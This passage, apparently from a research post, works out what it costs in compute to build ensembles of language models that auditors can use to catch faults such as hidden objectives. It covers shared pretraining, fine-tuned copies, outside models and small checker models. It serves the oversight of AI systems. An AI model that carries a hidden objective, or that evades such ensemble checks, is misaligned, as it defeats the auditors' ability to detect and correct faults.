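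Another objection comes from a commenter on the LessWrong page for *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues that set out the design. The commenter argues that a sufficiently powerful predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that something equivalent to a persistent goal could arise wherever its model of the world departs from reality. The formal argument covers departures that are errors relative to the posterior, because it counts any Predictor that causes too much harm as dangerous, whatever the reason. It does not cover departures already present in the posterior. Runs in an ensemble could differ in their errors relative to the posterior, but they would all share any departures in the posterior itself.

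If dangerous networks are not rare, Bengio and colleagues can fall back on a simpler argument. With enough compute, the Predictor should approach the posterior, and the system will be safe if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail. This argument does not show that a network is safe if its training stops early. Wiblin summarizes the views of critics who doubt that the approach would be as technically solid in practice, or would arrive soon enough to matter.

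Neither argument applies directly to the language models now available to ensemble builders, because their developers reward them for the effects of their answers. For those models $C_{\text{bad}}$ could be large, and only repeated training can show how often a recipe produces a given fault. If an auditor trained 300 networks from separate random starts and found the fault in none of them, they could be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 1% of runs. This result would hold only for the recipe tested and for faults the auditor could detect.

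## What each branch point costs in compute

Training repeatedly with the same recipe is the surest way to learn how often it produces a fault, but few builders can afford many pretraining runs. The compute an ensemble needs depends mainly on how much pretraining its members share and how much fine-tuning each one gets.

### The price of sharing less

Let $P$ be the compute for one pretraining run and $F$ the compute for fine-tuning one member. If $S$ members share the first fraction $f$ of pretraining, the builder pays for that part once and for everything after it $S$ times:

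$$C = P\,[f + S(1-f)] + S F.$$

Suppose an ensemble has five members, and fine-tuning each one takes a tenth of the compute of a full pretraining run ($F = 0.1P$). If the members branch after 62.5% of pretraining, the shared part takes $0.625P$, finishing pretraining takes $0.375P$ per member, and fine-tuning all five adds $0.5P$, for a total of $3.0P$. Including pretraining and fine-tuning, the total is $1.5P$ for five copies of one finished checkpoint and $5.5P$ for five separate pretraining runs.

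The value of $0.1P$ is only a round number. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives real figures for a 32-billion-parameter language model built at the Allen Institute for AI. On a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs), pretraining took about 47 days and fine-tuning about nine, so $F$ was about $0.19P$. At $2 per GPU-hour, the whole run would cost $2.75 million. The team later continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which adds about $0.1P$.

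Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, spends far more on the later stages. It built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026), a Cursor employee said roughly a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model and Cursor did the rest. If that means a quarter of all the compute, $F$ was about $3P$. The table gives the cost of five members in units of $P$, next to the retained share that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured in their small models.

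| Where the members part | Retained share | Cost if $F = 0.1P$ | Cost at Olmo 3's ratio | Cost at Composer 2's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | 1 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 20.0 |
| After 12.5% of pretraining | 0.66–0.72 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 19.5 |
| After 62.5% of pretraining | 0.25–0.38 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| After pretraining | Not measured | 1.5 | 2.0 | 16.0 |

Sharing the first 12.5% of pretraining saves only $0.5P$ of compute and loses about 31% of the disagreement between separate runs. Moving the branch point from 12.5% to 62.5% saves another $2P$ and loses about another 39%. The early part of the run is the worst part to share because it accounts for little of the compute and much of the disagreement.

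Fine-tuned copies save the most compute relative to separate pretraining runs when fine-tuning takes little compute. Five separate runs take 3.7 times as much compute as five copies if $F = 0.1P$, about three times as much at Olmo 3's ratio, and only 1.25 times as much at Composer 2's. Cursor states that 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 went into its own additional training and reinforcement learning, which makes $F$ about $5.7P$. At that ratio, five separate runs would take only 14% more compute than five copies.

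Few developers publish such figures, and the published ones vary enormously. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 4,000 GPU-hours of post-training out of roughly 250,000, so five copies of that model would take only $1.08P$. But the research group Epoch AI argues in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI built GPT-5 by scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggests that the best ratio depends on the budget. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. At 32%, $F$ is $0.47P$, so five fine-tuned copies take $3.4P$ of compute, compared with $7.4P$ for five separate runs.

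The formula assumes that the builder does the pretraining. Cursor started from a public checkpoint, so it used only $F$. Such a builder can fine-tune five open models from different developers with $5F$ of compute, about the same as for five copies of one model. This takes the least compute of any way to get separate pretraining histories, as long as the models have no hidden common ancestor. But the fourth- or fifth-best base may be noticeably weaker than the best. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company chose Kimi K2.5 by comparing candidates on coding knowledge, on keeping track of a program's state and on how well they predicted Cursor's own code.

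### Several pretraining runs with several copies of each

A builder can also pretrain $k$ models and fine-tune $m$ copies of each. Suppose a member's score on some test differs from the recipe's average by one random amount that comes from its pretraining run, with variance $\sigma_P^2$, and another that comes from its fine-tuning, with variance $\sigma_F^2$. The variance of the average over all $km$ members is then

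$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_F^2}{km}.$$

Extra copies reduce only the second term. In Yang and Park's test with randomly drawn pretrained models, the pretraining seed accounted for 73.6% of the variance. The table uses that split, sets the total variance of a single member to 1, and assumes that $F = 0.1P$.

| Pretraining runs | Copies of each | Cost in units of $P$ | Variance of the average |
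|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 100 | 11.0 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 1 | 5.5 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 2 | 6.0 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1 | 11.0 | 0.10 |

A hundred copies of one checkpoint cost as much as ten separate members but leave more than seven times the variance. To find the best number of copies, multiply the variance by the cost, $k(P + mF)$. The $k$ cancels, and the product is smallest at

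$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_F^2}{\sigma_P^2}\cdot\frac{P}{F}}.$$

This gives 1.9 copies if $F = 0.1P$, 1.4 at Olmo 3's ratio and 4.7 at EngGPT2's. At Composer 2's ratio it gives 0.35, so a builder who does their own pretraining should make one copy of each run and put any further compute into new runs. These numbers depend on Yang and Park's split, which comes from tiny models on a single artificial task.

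Combining separate runs with fine-tuned copies also seems to beat branching partway through pretraining. When members' predictions are fairly close, an ensemble's spread, corrected for its size, is roughly the average spread of its pairs. If an ensemble has three copies of one run and two of another, six of its ten pairs share no pretraining, so it would keep about 60% of the spread of separate runs even if copies of the same run never disagreed. With $F = 0.1P$, this ensemble takes $2.5P$ of compute. Five members that branch 62.5% of the way through pretraining take $3.0P$ and keep 25% to 38% of the spread.

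Three pretraining runs can supply an ensemble of five if two of the runs are each fine-tuned into two members, and eight of the ten pairs then come from separate runs. This ensemble costs $3.5P$ and keeps at least 80%, while branching 12.5% of the way through pretraining costs $5.0P$ and keeps about 69%. These figures come from arithmetic and still need testing on trained models.

An average over pairs can hide a weakness, though. If a fifth of pretraining runs produce a certain hidden objective, two runs will both have it 4% of the time, however many copies the builder makes of each. With five runs, the chance that all of them have it is 0.03%. Extra copies mainly help locate the source of a problem. If every copy of one run shows a behavior and no copy of another run does, the behavior probably arose in pretraining. If it varies among copies of the same run, fine-tuning is the more likely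 cause. This comparison requires at least two copies of each run.

Estimating both variances requires a full grid. Sadrtdinov and colleagues fine-tuned five networks from each of five checkpoints and used them to build both same-checkpoint and separate-checkpoint ensembles. If $F = 0.1P$, such a grid takes $7.5P$ of compute, 36% more than five separately pretrained members.

### One larger model for the same compute

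The builder could instead spend the whole budget on one larger model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compare the two options in terms of loss. Suppose an ensemble has $S$ members with $N$ parameters each, all trained on the same amount of text. For the same compute, a builder could train one model with $SN$ parameters on that text. Pooling lowers the ensemble's loss by its spread, and the single model's greater size lowers the loss by an amount that a second power law describes. The ensemble wins if

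$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{S}\right)c\,N^{-\gamma} > a\left(1-S^{-\alpha}\right)N^{-\alpha},$$

where the constants $a$, $c$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ come from fits to trained models. In every family they fitted, $\alpha$ is larger than $\gamma$, so the benefit of greater size shrinks faster than the benefit of pooling. If both laws continue to hold, the ensemble wins above the size

$$N^* = \left[\frac{a(1-S^{-\alpha})}{c(1-1/S)}\right]^{1/(\alpha-\gamma)}.$$

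That exponent makes the threshold very hard to estimate. For Pythia, $\alpha$ is about 0.191 and $\gamma$ about 0.138, so the exponent is about 19, and a 10% error in the bracket changes the threshold sixfold. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that a pair of Pythia-like models would overtake one model of twice the size somewhere between 2.9 trillion and 1.6 quadrillion parameters per member. That range comes only from varying their estimate of how unpredictable text is, so the full uncertainty is larger. For comparison, Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters.

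The comparison so far puts the single model at a disadvantage, because a developer with more compute would normally also train on more text. In the second version of the comparison, the larger model has $\sqrt{S}$ times the parameters and $\sqrt{S}$ times the text, or 2.24 times as much of each for five members. In theory this raises the threshold. The estimate for a pair of DataDecide models at matched compute is nevertheless lower, between 20 billion and 750 billion parameters per member, because it comes from a different family with different fits. That range includes the sizes of many commercial models, but it is too wide to be much use for planning. For three members to beat two, the same family would need 1.3 trillion to 620 trillion parameters per member.

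In the direct measurements, most ensembles had a higher loss than the larger model, although the gap generally narrowed as models grew. One comparison shows how much the extra text matters. Two DataDecide models with 371 million parameters each had a pooled loss of 0.559 nats per byte, while a 759-million-parameter model trained on the same text had a loss of 0.565. A 598-million-parameter model trained on more text, with almost exactly the same compute as the pair, matched the pair's loss.

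For an auditor, that tie favors ensembles, because the pair predicted as well as the single model and the auditor can also measure disagreement between its two members.

Ensembles do better when text is scarce. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. In their experiments on 200 million tokens, single models with ordinary settings eventually overfitted, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Raising the weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, to as much as 30 times its usual strength fixed this, but they estimated that a single model of any size could not reach a loss below 3.43.

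An ensemble of only three models with 300 million parameters each did better than that limit. When Kim and colleagues used larger models and more of them, their estimated limit fell to 3.17. They calculated that the ordinary recipe would need about five times as much text to match it.

The advantage also appeared when they continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical text. Their eight pooled copies, each trained on four billion tokens, scored 40.6%, against 39.2% for a single copy trained on 73 billion. The advantage matters less to a builder who has plenty of text, and fewer or smaller members may not be enough to produce it. Kim and colleagues estimated that even an unlimited number of 150-million-parameter members would do worse than the best single model.

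### What a new architecture adds

A member with a new architecture takes at least $P + F$ in compute, and usually more. *LinMix* (2026) trained two designs, each with a billion parameters, on the same 32 billion tokens. The one modeled on OLMo 2 took 233 GPU-hours, and the one modeled on Qwen 3.5 took 272, or 17% more. At 100 million parameters, the Qwen-based design took 1.5 times as long as the other. *LinMix* attributes the gap to a fixed overhead in some of the Qwen-based design's layers, which matters less in larger models.

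The final run also uses only part of a project's compute. The experiments that *LinMix* reports used about 34,000 GPU-hours, but the whole project used an estimated 51,000, including preliminary work and failed jobs. Epoch AI has compared research and final-run spending at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai to see whether companies that follow the leaders need fewer experiments. With only three companies to compare, it found the evidence inconclusive.

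Some of the work has to be repeated for each design. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 at four learning rates in parallel, running each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, because nobody can yet predict the best settings for a given base model. A second copy of the same checkpoint could reuse the winning setting, so an extra copy takes somewhat less compute than $F$. A new architecture needs its own search and can also require software changes. For Olmo Hybrid, a relative of Olmo 3 with a hybrid architecture, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists changes to how the fine-tuning software divided the model and long texts among GPUs and how it saved memory.

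A member with a different architecture may also be weaker, at least on a first attempt, because the developer's experience is with the old design. The auditor then has more ordinary errors to investigate.

### What outside models cost

The builder pays only to use outside models, not to train them. The Decoder reports Cursor's own figures for a benchmark on which Composer 2.5, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored about the same. Composer 2.5 cost less than a dollar per task, and the others cost up to eleven dollars. At eleven dollars per task, the $2.75 million for one 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 run would pay for 250,000 tasks. Outside models would therefore be far cheaper than another pretraining run for a builder who checks a few thousand important decisions, but might not be for one who checks millions. They would probably also be stronger than the model from that run.

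Buying access to models from vendors has several drawbacks that the prices don't reflect. A vendor may limit who can use its strongest model or which requests it will answer, and a refusal is useless as a second opinion. The buyer may also pay two vendors for models that share one pretraining run. The Decoder reported that Cursor did not at first disclose that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, and that this emerged only after Kimi employees examined the model. Until then, a builder could have paired the two models believing they were unrelated.

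### Running every member

Five full-sized members use five times as much compute to answer a question as one does, wherever they branch. Kim and colleagues count the compute an ensemble uses to generate text as the sum of what its members use. If $R$ is the compute that one member uses over its working life, the total is $C + SR$. Suppose that $R = P$ and $F = 0.1P$. Five copies then use $6.5P$ in total and five separately pretrained members use $10.5P$, or 1.6 times as much. Counting only the compute to build the ensembles, the ratio is 3.7. The more an ensemble will be used, the smaller the share of total compute that a builder saves by sharing one pretraining run.

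Running costs may become more important, as Epoch AI discusses in a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make use of longer outputs, and that developers cannot spread the cost of those outputs over many users as they can with the cost of training. Epoch AI agrees with much of this but points out that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

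Most ways to avoid running every member of an ensemble on each input discard the members' disagreement. Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model on text generated by their eight-member ensemble. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement in loss and took an eighth of the compute to run. Builders can also average the parameters of copies in one loss basin to make a single model, called a "model soup". Sadrtdinov and colleagues note that soups usually do slightly worse than the ensemble on familiar inputs and better on unfamiliar ones. Both methods produce a single model, so neither helps someone looking for a member that differs from the rest.

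An auditor can instead run the full ensemble on a random sample of requests. If one member answers every request and four others check 2% of them, the compute used to answer requests rises by 8%. If a hidden objective affects 50 requests, the sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them. Checking the riskiest requests would work better than random sampling if the auditor can identify them.

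### Smaller members

A separate pretraining run takes the least compute when the model is small. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model with 1.7 billion parameters took 790 GPU-hours on 100 billion tokens, while one with 3 billion took 6,300 on 500 billion tokens. Eight of the smaller models would take about as much compute as one of the larger. In the *LinMix* experiments, a model with 4 billion parameters took about 1,700 GPU-hours and one with a billion took 233. A builder could train one large model and four small, separately pretrained checkers for about 1.5 times the compute of the large model alone. Adding four more fine-tuned copies of the large model instead would take nearly the same compute if $F = 0.1P$, but the copies would share all of its pretraining.

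Ensembles of smaller models can also be accurate for the compute they use. In reward-model experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, an ensemble of five separately pretrained models with 770 million parameters each won about as often on summaries as a single model with 3 billion, and slightly more often on assistant replies.

Small models are also the only ones that most researchers can afford to train by the hundred. An auditor using 300 clean runs to show that a fault affects fewer than about 1% of them would pay roughly $690 million for pretraining alone at the size of the larger Olmo 3 model. *LinMix* trained 3,072 models with 30 million parameters each in about 700 GPU-hours, which would cost $1,400 at $2 an hour. But the smallest models may be unable to learn the objective in question, so a clean result from them is weak evidence about a model a thousand times larger.

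A checker's size also limits which faults it can detect. Small models disagree more than large ones because they make more errors, so many of their disagreements will be false alarms. They may also miss a subtle fault that only a model as capable as the one under review would recognize. A small checker that is much less capable than the model under review is therefore most useful where a person or a program can easily settle each disagreement.
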